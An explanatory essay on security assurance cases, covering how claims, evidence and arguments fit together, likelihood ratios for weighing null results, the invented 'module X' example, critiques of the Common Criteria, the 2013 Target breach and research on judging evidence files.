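# From a pile of security evidence to a case that supports a claim: structure, relevance and the combination of weak evidence

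## Evidence, claims and arguments in computer security

A security case is a documented justification for a claim about the security of a computer system. It consists of the claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. Developers write security cases for people who must decide whether to rely on a system, such as customers, certifiers and regulators. The security case is one form of the assurance case, a method that grew out of safety engineering, much of it for nuclear plants. Engineers have since extended the method to reliability and security.

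Assurance, in this field, means justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which assurance is the grounds for that confidence. Under either definition, people can have assurance only about a statement that could turn out to be false, not about a system in general.

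A claim is a statement that can be true or false. In *Arguing Security*, Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock (2007) accept "The tool detected no defects" as a claim, but reject "Run static analysis tool Z" because it is an instruction and "Hazard Log for System Y" because it is the name of a document. They also prefer "acceptably secure", with a reference to the document that defines what is acceptable, to "secure", because it allows for trade-offs between risk and cost. A usable claim must also specify the version of the system, the kind of attacker and the conditions of use.

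Evidence is any recorded fact offered for or against a claim, including test results, design documents, incident logs and staff qualifications. Rhodes, Boland and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, add that evidence should ideally be objective and repeatable, and that a reader must be able to trace it to its source. The argument is the stated reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A large claim needs more than one step of reasoning, so the writer splits it into subclaims, and those into smaller ones, until evidence can support each of the smallest directly. Several notations exist for drawing the resulting tree.

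### Module X

*Evidence of Assurance* (Weinstock and Lipson, 2013; first published in 2008) gives a worked example about an invented piece of software called module X. The claim is that module X contains none of the common coding defects that lead to vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit. A typical defect is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than that area can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. Attackers had exploited buffer overflows more than any other class of vulnerability when Goodenough and colleagues wrote.

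Weinstock and Lipson distinguish claims that a system has some required property, such as keeping data confidential, from claims that it has no exploitable vulnerabilities. The claim about module X is of the second kind. A single defect is enough to refute it, but no ordinary amount of testing can prove it. A formal proof can sometimes prove it for a given portion of code.

The file on module X holds four items of evidence. Every programmer on the team has a certificate from a secure coding course. Experienced colleagues reviewed the code and found no defects. A static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, reported no problems. The developer also commissioned a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack the software as a real intruder would, and they found no vulnerabilities.

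The certificates are evidence of prevention, because people who know how defects arise should write fewer of them. The review, the scan and the penetration test are all null results, meaning searches for flaws or attacks that found none. Goodenough and colleagues describe a very similar set of evidence for a claim about buffer overflows, with tests using invalid input in place of module X's penetration test. They argue that good coding practice helps to prevent the defect, that each of the other methods can detect it, and that none did (or the team corrected what was found), so the evidence supports the claim. They add that further information could still show the claim to be wrong. The file and any numbers attached to module X are illustrative.

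### The comparison with a court case

Most writers on the subject compare an assurance case to a legal one. In Weinstock and Lipson's version, the "jury" consists of the system's stakeholders, or of third parties who represent them, such as independent experts, certifiers and regulators. The jury decides whether the case is credible. Skilful argument matters in both settings, but it fails without supporting evidence.

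The burden of proof lies with the developer. Weinstock and Lipson quote a committee of the US National Research Council that considered software "guilty until proven innocent", so the developer has to convince the certifier or regulator that the software is dependable. They also suggest that something like precedent could apply. If a new case differs from a widely accepted one only in that the system faces a less hostile environment, reviewers should accept it readily.

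The comparison with a trial is limited because a trial concerns past events, while a security case concerns a system that its owners keep changing and intelligent adversaries keep studying. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that attackers may invalidate a case's assumptions without warning, so security cases will need revisiting more often than safety or reliability cases.

### From reactor safety to software security

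Britain's nuclear industry has written safety cases for its plant designs since the 1957 accident at Windscale, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) traces the wider spread of safety cases to a British committee under Lord Robens. In its 1972 report, the committee held that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods.

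Accidents then did much to spread the use of safety cases. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and the inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of safety cases being introduced. The fall is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes the industry made after the disaster.

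The early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor type in which computers took on more functions, including the emergency shutdown, and the engineers working on the safety case realised that they had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative. They therefore required an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals. Rushby thinks this explicit argument is still the main novelty of assurance cases, because the committees that write ordinary standards usually specify the evidence and leave the argument unstated.

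Safety cases then spread to software. According to Bloomfield and Bishop's *Safety and Assurance Cases* (2010), a 1997 British defence standard was the first to explicitly require a safety case for software. Their own firm, Adelard, had drafted the requirement. Participants in a June 2004 workshop in Florence later decided to pursue assurance cases for security, and further meetings near Washington, in Ispra and in Edinburgh took up the plan between 2005 and 2007. The US Department of Homeland Security published both *Arguing Security* and the 2008 article by Weinstock and Lipson on its website for software developers. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of assurance cases, lists security cases as a type alongside safety and reliability cases.

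### Three statements and an open question

The introduction to the 2008 article contains three statements about evidence. One is that unstructured "piles" of evidence give no assurance, just as a heap of exhibits does not win a trial. Somebody has to choose the items and explain how each relates to a particular claim, and a folder containing the four documents on module X leaves that work to the reader.

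Weinstock and Lipson also state that the strength of an item of evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. The certificates in the file are good evidence that the programmers have studied secure coding, but much weaker evidence that module X is free of defects, because trained people make mistakes and may not have applied their training to this code.

Finally, evidence that is weak alone may be compelling when combined with other evidence. Weinstock and Lipson write that the certificates alone would not convince any reasonable reviewer, but a code review can show that the team used what it had learned, and static analysis can show that no common errors remain that the tool can detect. These items strengthen each other because they differ in kind and each covers something the others leave open. Combining evidence does not always have this effect, since four certificates from the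 same course would all leave the same gaps.

All three statements are the considered judgement of experienced practitioners. The article supports them with examples and the legal comparison, not with measurements, and calls for many more scientific studies of whether accepted practices work. It describes the quality of a particular piece of evidence, and the "evidential force" of several pieces together, as an open research area outside its scope. It therefore claims that weak items can add up, but doesn't say how much they add up to. Two years later, Rhodes and colleagues still listed as an open issue what evidence, and how much of it, is enough to verify a claim.

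Researchers have made progress since then, but practice has been slow to follow. Herd and colleagues observe that the common notations leave experts to judge how several supports for one claim combine, and what to do when those supports depend on each other. Methods exist for calculating confidence in a whole case. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) compare the effort that three of them require, and cite earlier findings that this extra effort keeps practitioners from adopting such methods.

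### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Comparing the strength of items of evidence, singly or in combination, requires a measure of strength. Probability can serve as one if it means a degree of belief, which is how likely a person judges something to be on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses it in this sense. An assessor's confidence in a claim is the probability they assign to its being true, and their doubt is the remainder, so a confidence of 0.8 leaves a doubt of 0.2.

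Odds express this belief as confidence divided by doubt. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and a confidence of 0.5 to odds of 1 to 1. Dividing 4 by 4 + 1 converts odds of 4 to 1 back to a confidence of 0.8. The prior odds are the odds an assessor gives a claim before counting the evidence in question.

The likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should move them. Write *c* for the claim, ¬*c* for its negation and *e* for the evidence. Then

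$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

where the top line is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom line the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The new odds are the prior odds times this ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds where they were.

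An invented example shows the arithmetic. A woman has mislaid her keys, and the claim is that they are not in her winter coat. She starts at even odds, 1 to 1, then pats the pockets quickly and feels nothing. If the keys are somewhere else, the probability of feeling nothing is 1. If they are in the coat, a quick pat misses them one time in five, so the probability is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the new odds are 5 to 1, and her confidence that the keys are not in the coat rises from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent.

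Counting gives the same answer. On 100 such mornings, the keys are in the coat on 50 and elsewhere on 50. Patting the coat finds nothing on all 50 mornings when they are elsewhere and on 10 of the mornings when they are in the coat. So the pat finds nothing on 60 mornings, and on 50 of those the keys are elsewhere.

Now suppose she wears thick gloves and would miss the keys 19 times in 20. If she again feels nothing, the ratio is only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, and her confidence rises only to 51 per cent. "I checked and found nothing" is true in both cases, but in the second it is very weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and they trace this way of weighing it to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They add that these probabilities are practical to work with because people usually find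 it easier to judge how likely a concrete observation would be, given some state of the world, than to judge the state of the world from the observation.

The null results in module X's file are like the pat on the coat, in that each records a search that found nothing. A module without defects would very probably pass a review, a scan and a penetration test, so the value of each result depends mostly on how often that search would miss a real defect. When the items are independent, their ratios multiply. The certificates fit this scheme less well because they do not record a search. Their ratio depends on whether teams behind clean modules hold such certificates more often than teams behind defective ones. If the employer sends every programmer on the course, the ratio may be close to 1.

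## What goes wrong when evidence is only collected

### The unsorted file on module X

An assessor needs to know what each search looked for and which code it covered before she can put a likelihood ratio on any of the documents about module X. The folder holds four good results and no covering note, so suppose she phones the developer to ask. The answers below are invented, like the rest of the example. The developer is now selling version 1.4.

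| Document | Version | Code covered | What people looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course certificates | none | none | nothing in module X itself |
| Code review | 1.2 | all except a purchased library that reads image files | the scanning tool's early warnings, then anything else suspicious |
| Static analysis | 1.3 | all except the same library | the defects for which the tool has rules |
| Penetration test | 1.1 | the network interface | ways to read another customer's data |

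The claim is that module X contains none of the common coding defects that lead to vulnerabilities. The penetration testers tested a different claim, that customers cannot read each other's data. Their result is somewhat relevant to coding defects, because exploiting a defect is one way to reach the data, but they had no reason to pursue a defect that led elsewhere. A reader given only the folder would probably take all four documents as support for whichever claim she had in mind.

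Nobody examined the purchased library. This is hard to notice from the documents, because writers of test reports seldom list the work that nobody did. To find the gap, the assessor would have to list everything the claim covers and then look for evidence on each part.

The table also shows that the review and the scan overlap. The reviewers started from the tool's warnings, so treating the two as separate searches partly counts the same search twice. The three searches also concern three different versions, none of which is on sale. A programmer could have introduced a defect in any later change.

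Finally, the assessor learns that module X crashed twice during the penetration test when the testers sent it malformed input. The testers could not turn the crash into an attack, and they were contracted to report only confirmed vulnerabilities, so they mentioned it in an email to the project manager. Such a crash can be a sign of a buffer overflow, which makes the email the most important document for this claim. The email is missing from the folder because whoever filled the folder was collecting support for the product, and nobody had set aside a place for findings that count against it.

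The developer can fill some of these gaps by repeating the tests on version 1.4, but others are permanent. If the reviewers kept no notes, nobody can reconstruct which functions they read closely. Weinstock and Lipson warn that once a system exists, gathering enough evidence for a strong security claim is difficult, expensive and often impossible. They advise developers to draft the security case at the start of the design, even if it is vague, because the draft shows which records to keep and which evidence the normal process will fail to produce.

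### Why one gap can be enough

If engineers overlook a rare fault in a pump, the fault does harm only as often as chance triggers it. But an attacker searches for such faults and, after finding one, can trigger it at will. The share of defects that the developer has removed is therefore a poor guide to security.

Ross Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a simplified calculation. Suppose a large operating system contains a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. A poorly equipped attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and a government defender for 10 million. The attacker can expect to find one bug a year (a million bugs times 1,000 hours, divided by a billion) and the defender 10,000. But the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. With ten times as many testers, the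 defender would still need about ten years on average to find it, and by then the attacker would have found nine more.

The defender in this example could collect a huge number of reports of genuine bugs, found and fixed, and the attack would very probably still succeed. However, Anderson notes that real vulnerabilities come in families. If 90 per cent of them are stack overflows, a kind of buffer overflow, then adopting a compiler that traps stack overflows deals with all of those at once. He also thinks the calculation need not apply to a component simple enough to verify. So a small module with complete coverage, or a measure that rules out a whole class of defect, may be worth more than thousands of individual findings.

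The gap may also be in something the testers never thought to attack. Weinstock and Lipson compare this to the scene in *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in which a master swordsman displays his skill and Indiana Jones shoots him. The swordsman's defence assumed an opponent with a sword. Evidence about a system's defences is limited in the same way when it rests on an unstated assumption about how attackers will behave.

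### The implicit argument in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software products. Governments in North America and Europe agreed on it in the 1990s to replace their separate national schemes. A vendor writes a document that describes the product, the security problem it addresses and the functions it must have. The vendor also chooses what evidence to supply, and the standard offers seven ready-made packages, numbered in order of increasing rigour. A licensed laboratory then checks the product and the documents.

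Most of the standard's requirements for evidence come with a short statement of purpose, and together these statements imply an argument for why the evidence should justify confidence in a product. Ankrum and Kromholz had already modelled that argument. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) reconstructed it from the 2009 edition (version 3.1, revision 3) to criticise it. They knew of nobody who had assessed a safety or security standard this way before.

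The analyst, Graydon, first chose the top claim, that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets. This is the claim users want a successful evaluation to support. In his reconstruction, every document the standard requires became evidence, and every stated purpose became a claim between the evidence and the top claim. For instance, the developer's security documentation and the evaluators' report on their site visit support the claim that security measures at the developer's premises are adequate. He kept the standard's wording where he could, along with its ambiguities and missing steps, so that a flaw in the standard would appear as a flaw in the argument.

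He then criticised the argument a few steps at a time, looking for vague terms, unstated assumptions, known fallacies and supposedly independent lines of reasoning that relied on the same support. He also considered what evidence good practice would add. Under the rule he applied, developers should provide every useful kind of evidence unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk and the expected gain in confidence. Finally, he returned to the text of the standard and discarded any complaint that came only from his own reconstruction.

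This process produced 173 issues, of which he discarded 52. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations of what the evidence showed, and 33 concerned other problems, mostly vague wording.

One of the 60 is the version problem from module X's file. The standard does not require complete evidence that the developer built the product from the source code that the evaluators examined. The packages from level 4 upwards require source code detailed enough to generate the product without further design decisions. As Graydon and Kelly point out, knowing that the developer could have built the product from this code is different from knowing that he did. At the two highest levels, the evaluator must also check that the production procedures yield the product supplied for testing, but might overlook subtle differences. Automated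 builds with saved logs would provide most of the missing evidence at little cost.

Testing is another example. At the higher levels, the tests must cover every subsystem or module in the design, but the standard doesn't require developers to measure how much of the code inside each module the tests execute. Developers of airborne software routinely measure this, and their standard requires tests to execute every statement even in less critical programs. The requirements for development tools leave a similar gap. A tool must have clear and complete documentation, but documentation only explains what the tool's output means, not whether it is correct. The scanner used on module X could have a flawless manual and still miss half the buffer overflows.

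The vendor must also explain why the chosen package of evidence suits the product. Under a companion document, evaluators accept any explanation that is not obviously inconsistent with the rest of the vendor's description. A customer may therefore believe that an expert has judged the evidence sufficient for the product's intended use, when the expert has only checked the vendor's documents for obvious inconsistencies.

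The total of 121 issues deserves less weight than the examples. One analyst, who was not a security specialist, decided what counted as an issue, and Graydon and Kelly know of no objective measure of each issue's severity. They left the companion document out of the reconstruction, and they accept that experienced evaluators might apply a flawed standard sensibly. They had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same issues a careful reader would have found in the same few weeks without reconstructing the argument. However, a reader can check each example against the standard, and experts had reviewed and revised the text several times without removing these problems.

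### Target, 2013

An organisation can hold a valid certificate and suffer a serious breach soon afterwards. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, describes such a case at Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States. Target's chief financial officer testified that the company had been certified in September 2013 under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on merchants. Attackers reportedly entered its network on 12 November. They stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

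The attackers reportedly entered Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which had remote access for billing and project management. They then reached the cash registers, by a route not described in public accounts, and installed software that copied card data from the registers' memory. Target's intrusion detection system raised urgent alerts on 30 November and around 2 December, when the attackers installed the programs that would send the data out. The security team did not respond, and had not allowed the system to delete such programs automatically. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

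According to Target's annual filing, the assessor had examined the part of the network that handles payment cards. The contractor's password gave access to a different part. The card standard requires two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks. But the billing system was technically separate from the payment system, and Target rarely required two-factor authentication from minor contractors, according to a former manager there.

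The certificate therefore supported a claim about one part of the network at one time. To conclude from it that customers' card data was safe, a reader also needed the side-claim that nobody could get into that part from the rest of the network. Anyone who wrote out the argument might well have noticed that this side-claim needed evidence. But a written case prepared in September could not have guaranteed that staff would act on an alert in November.

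The assessor may also have been wrong to find that Target met the standard. Some analysts suspect that the attackers used a default account in management software, and the standard requires merchants to remove or change such accounts. In that case, the assessment would be at fault, and the standard's requirements might have been adequate. The Senate Commerce Committee staff worked from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its forensic investigation, so their account cannot settle whether Target met the standard.

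The Target breach also suggests that an attacker may need more than one gap. The staff analysed the breach as a chain of steps, all of which the attackers had to complete, while Target needed to stop only one. The contractor's weakness would have mattered much less if someone had acted on the alerts. One gap can disprove a claim that a module has no vulnerabilities, but an organisation with several layers of defence may survive one. The breach also does not show that certification is useless, because one breach at a certified company does not measure how often certified and uncertified companies are breached.

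### How people judge a thick file

Psychological experiments on related tasks give some reason to doubt that an experienced reader will sort an unsorted folder of evidence in her head.

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) tested whether more material improves judgement. His 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, read a young man's life history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and stated how confident they were in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20 per cent. From the first instalment to the last, average accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent, while average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

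Other experiments tested the effect of irrelevant information. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. People told only that the student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, made fairly extreme predictions. Others were also told facts that a separate group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants the student kept. Their predictions were closer to the average, sometimes much closer.

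A bead experiment that James Shanteau published in 1975 shows the same pattern in a task with a correct answer. One box held 70 per cent white beads and 30 per cent red, and another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, returning each before the next draw, and participants judged the probability that it was the mostly white one. After two white beads the likelihood ratio is (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4, so someone who started at even odds should be about 84 per cent confident. Drawing another white bead and a red one should leave that confidence unchanged, because the pair is equally probable from either box. The participants' average was 69 per cent after the first two beads, 64 per cent after one such pair and 61 per cent after another.

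Security reviewers usually have to justify their decisions to someone, but this may not make them more careful about irrelevant material. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) tested 160 students, using the grade prediction task and a second task about a psychotherapy patient. Only some of them expected to defend their judgements. The irrelevant facts included that the student whose grade was being predicted was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. Participants who expected to defend their judgements diluted their predictions more. They also responded more strongly to additional relevant facts, which suggests that accountability made them use more of all the information they received without making them better at telling which of it was useful.

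Later work has made the dilution effect look less dependable. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* repeated the grade experiment in a preregistered study with 796 participants and did not reproduce the effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, attribute the original result to irrelevant details that made the student seem a less typical example of a hard or lazy worker. More typical details could remove or reverse the effect. Sanborn and colleagues (2015), in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, found that people in a simple perceptual task weighed mixed evidence accurately but overrated relevant evidence when it stood alone. If reviewers do the same, adding irrelevant documents might correct their overconfidence, although it would be better to reduce it directly.

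None of these experiments involved security reviewers. Most participants were students who judged people or beads in a single sitting, whereas a certifier knows the field, can ask for further tests and may spend weeks on one product. The results also differ, since Oskamp's judges became more confident as they received more material, while dilution makes people more cautious. This is perhaps because Oskamp's instalments all seemed relevant to the young man's life, while the tennis did not seem relevant to the grades.

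The weaker conclusion probably carries over, namely that the amount of material can change a person's judgement without adding any information about the question. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, an experiment on judgements of a product, attributes dilution partly to an ordinary rule of conversation: listeners assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant. A reviewer who receives forty documents from a developer has good reason to assume the same, which makes the conclusion especially plausible for evidence files. The effect could also favour a bad product, if the report of a crash loses some of its force among thirty-nine harmless documents.

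### The case for checklists and standard packages

Many buyers and regulators nevertheless rely on fixed lists of required evidence, for good reasons. A list takes little effort to apply. Insurers' laboratories test burglar alarms in a similar way. Anderson describes an evaluator who knows what an alarm should do and might spend two weeks, or $15,000, looking for flaws before writing a report. The insurer does not have to follow a new line of reasoning for every model. A standard package of evidence also saves work across many products, because a committee decides once what developers should supply.

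Standard packages also make products comparable. A buyer choosing between two firewalls can learn something if both passed the same package at level 4. Two security cases by different authors can be harder to compare because they may divide the problem differently and rest on different assumptions.

Perhaps the best argument for a list of required evidence is that a developer cannot argue his way out of it. If the list includes a penetration test of the shipped version, he must run it, however well he can explain why it is unnecessary. Graydon and Kelly's finding supports this view, because the weakness they found in the vendor's choice of evidence arose where the standard allowed a written justification instead of specifying the evidence. The airborne software standard, by contrast, sets the required evidence according to the consequences of a failure.

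Research on prediction also gives some support for using a checklist. Simple statistical formulas have usually predicted outcomes better than human experts, partly because a formula gives each fact the same weight every time. A fixed list is consistent in the same way. But researchers fit such formulas to known outcomes, while people usually choose the items on a security checklist by judgement, so the checklist may make the same mistakes every time.

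These advantages justify a list as a minimum. A named evaluator has judged that a product that passes went through certain activities, and its developer has not skipped the obvious ones. Whether the product is secure enough for a particular use depends on things that whoever wrote the list could not know, such as who will attack the product and how its owner will configure it. Anderson gives the example of Windows NT, which obtained a US government security rating on condition that it ran on workstations without disks, so a buyer with ordinary workstations could learn little from the rating.

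Lists also go out of date. A laboratory may require a lock to resist picking for ten minutes but have no test for bumping, a technique for forcing locks that has improved greatly. A lock with a ten-year-old certificate may now be easy to bump, and better picks may open it in two or three minutes. Some German laboratories have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American laboratories have been reluctant to do so.

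Commercial pressure can also weaken a list of evidence. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor pays for the evaluation and so has a motive to choose the least demanding laboratory. Governments license the laboratories, and the threat of losing the licence is meant to counteract this. Developers who write their own security cases have a similar motive to present the product well, and written cases have failed too, so commercial pressure alone is not a reason to prefer structured arguments to lists.

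Graydon and Kelly suggest that a standard that lists kinds of evidence should require developers either to supply each kind, or its equivalent, or to show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in confidence. They note that some standards already contain such a rule. Under it, the developer of module X could still leave the image library out of the review, but would have to state and justify the omission.

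## How strong an item is depends on the claim

Weinstock and Lipson use two fingerprints to show why nobody can grade evidence without knowing the claim. A prosecutor claims that John Doe was at a crime scene. Investigators found a partial print at the scene that matches Doe with 85 per cent probability, and a full print ten miles away that matches him with 99 per cent probability. An expert who didn't know the claim would prefer the full print, but the partial print is much stronger evidence for the prosecutor's claim.

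The likelihood ratio explains the difference. Doe could have left a print ten miles away whether or not he ever went to the scene, so the full print is about equally probable in both cases and its ratio is close to 1, however well it matches. The partial print is far more probable if Doe was at the scene than if he was not. The full print would be the better evidence for the claim that Doe had visited the place ten miles away. If a camera had recorded him leaving the full print at the time of the crime, that print would count against the prosecutor's claim.

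The partial print supports the claim that Doe was at the scene at some time, but if he had delivered a parcel there a week earlier, it would hardly support the claim that he was there during the crime.

### Two kinds of security claim

Weinstock and Lipson distinguish two kinds of security claim: that a system has its required properties, and that it has no exploitable vulnerabilities. The two kinds need different evidence. The usual required properties are confidentiality (only permitted people can read the data), integrity (only permitted people can change it) and availability (the service works when users need it). Many lists add authentication (checking who a user is), authorisation (admitting only legitimate users) and non-repudiation (ensuring that people cannot successfully deny actions they took).

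Suppose module X must lock an account after five wrong passwords. A tester enters five wrong passwords, then the right one, and the module rejects it. This result is strong evidence that the lock works, but very weak evidence that nobody can get in without a password, because an attacker may find a route that avoids the password check.

The wording of a claim does not always show which kind it is. "Only the owner of an account can read its data" looks like a required property, but a single vulnerability anywhere in the system could make it false. Asking what would refute the claim is safer than classifying it by its wording.

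Weinstock and Lipson also discuss survivability, the ability of a system to fulfil its mission despite attacks, accidents and failures. A developer might claim that the service will be running again within an hour of an attack. A recovery drill is good evidence for that claim, but it has no bearing on whether attackers can get in.

### Writing a claim precise enough to test

"Module X is secure" is too vague to test. The developer could replace it with a narrower claim: "In version 1.4 of module X, with default settings, the login form contains no injection flaw that a person on the internet without an account could exploit." An injection flaw lets an attacker pass commands to a program through a field meant for data. For instance, the attacker types part of a database command into the username field, and the database executes it.

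Each phrase in the new claim determines what would count against it. A flaw in version 1.3 would not refute it, nor would a flaw that only an administrator could exploit.

One way to test a claim's wording is to imagine a finding and ask whether two assessors would agree that it refutes the claim. If the claim is that module X has no serious weaknesses, they could argue for a long time about whether a crash like the two in its earlier penetration test is serious. An engineer can examine the crash and give an answer if the claim is instead that no input makes module X write outside its reserved memory.

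A precise claim may also be too narrow to be useful. In one of Weinstock and Lipson's examples, tests with attacks of type A are the evidence for a claim that the system is secure against attacks of type A. The evidence fits the claim well, but a customer wants protection from attacks of every type. The developer would need several such claims, and a reason to think that the list of types is complete. In the extreme case, a developer could claim that module X contains no defect that the scanner can detect. A clean scan would prove this claim, but the customer would learn only that the scan was clean.

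### From what was measured to what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish two kinds of claim. The assessor first states a measured claim, which describes what the evidence is, and then justifies a useful claim, which describes what the measurement means for the system.

In one example, engineers test a program with cases derived from its requirements. The measured claim is that these tests achieved a specified level of code coverage. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that the developers have disabled. Engineers consider such code hazardous because a fault may make it reachable, with unpredictable results. The step from the measured claim to the useful one may need a side-claim, for example that the testers measured coverage on the executable code rather than the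 source code, because a compiler can add instructions that have no counterpart in the source.

Confidence in the useful claim is then the product of two numbers:

$$\text{conf(useful)} = P(\text{useful} \mid \text{measured}) \times \text{conf(side-claim)}$$

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident in the side-claim and thinks that, if it holds, the coverage result makes the absence of unreachable code 95 per cent probable. Her confidence in the useful claim is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat the measured claim as certain, since it should only state what the evidence is, but they allow multiplying by a further factor if there is doubt about it.

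For the scan of module X, the measured claim is that the tool gave no warnings on version 1.3, apart from the purchased library. The useful claim is that version 1.4 contains no common coding defects. Most of the doubt is about whether the first claim supports the second, and documenting the scan more carefully would not remove that doubt. Likewise, a better match for the full fingerprint would improve only the measurement.

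Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure devised by I. J. Good to judge whether a measurement distinguishes a claim from its negation. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measured claim if the useful claim is true divided by its probability if the useful claim is false. The result is positive for evidence that favours the useful claim, negative for evidence against it and zero for evidence that makes no difference. With logarithms to base 10, a ratio of 10 has a weight of 1, a ratio of 100 has a weight of 2 and a ratio of one tenth has a weight of −1. An assessor can combine independent items by adding their weights.

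An assessor needs this measure as well as the probability of the claim given the evidence, because that probability may be high for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, if she was 95 per cent confident in the claim before reading a worthless document, she will still be 95 per cent confident afterwards.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether a program's output is correct. Engineers had extensively validated the oracle against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed a little, and the old validation contains no information about how the oracle handles the changed ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this seemingly strong evidence of the oracle's soundness has a weight of zero. They are clearly right about the changed requirements, but the conclusion is perhaps too harsh overall, because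 the validation still makes it less likely that the oracle is wrong about the requirements that stayed the same.

They score that example with a different measure, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. This measure always ranks items in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so the choice between them matters little here. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers on such measures. They think an assessor gets most of the benefit from judging each probability as low, medium or high, provided she asks how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

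### What a clean result is worth

For a null result, let *c* be the claim that no flaw of a certain kind exists, and let *d* be the probability that a test would find such a flaw if there were one. Suppose also that the test raises no false alarms. If the claim is true, the test is certain to come back clean. If the claim is false, it comes back clean only when it misses the flaw, which has probability 1 − *d*. The ratio for a clean result is therefore

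$$\frac{P(\text{clean} \mid c)}{P(\text{clean} \mid \neg c)} = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

The woman who patted her coat for her keys had a *d* of 0.8, so her ratio was 5.

Suppose the developer of module X commissions a new penetration test of version 1.4. The testers spend most of their time on the login form, which is part of module X, and find nothing. The table applies this result to three claims. The values of *d* are invented.

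| Claim | *d* | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (base 10) | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection flaw in the login form | 0.9 | 10 | 1.00 | 91% |
| No common coding defect in module X | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 67% |
| No exploitable flaw in the whole system | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 53% |

The same report is good evidence for the claim about the login form and almost no evidence for the claim about the whole system. The true difference in confidence is probably larger than the last column shows, because an assessor would not normally start all three claims at 50 per cent. The claim about the whole system cannot be more probable than the claim about the login form, because a system free of exploitable flaws must also have a login form free of them. If the assessor starts at 80 per cent for the login form and 5 per cent for the whole system, the clean result raises her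 confidence to about 98 per cent and 5.5 per cent.

Coverage accounts for much of the variation in *d*. Suppose the system has one flaw, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the testers examine an eighth of the system and would notice 80 per cent of the flaws there, *d* is 0.125 × 0.8, or 0.1. Perfect testers who examined the same eighth would raise *d* only to 0.125 and the ratio to 1.14. The purchased library in module X sets a similar limit. If a defect has a one in three chance of being in the library, even a perfect review of the rest of the code has a ratio of only 3.

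Developers rarely know *d* exactly. They can estimate it by planting flaws and counting how many the testers find, though planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. An assessor who is unsure of *d* should average the probabilities of missing a flaw, not the ratios. Suppose she thinks the testers are equally likely to be good, with *d* at 0.9, or poor, with *d* at 0.1. Their average chance of missing a flaw is 0.5, so the ratio is 2. Averaging the two ratios would give about 5.6, which is far too high.

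False alarms weaken a clean result. If a test raises an alarm on a flawless module with probability *f*, the ratio becomes (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*). A scanner that flags half of all defective modules and half of all flawless ones has a ratio of 1, so its clean reports don't help distinguish flawless modules from defective ones.

### When nothing has happened

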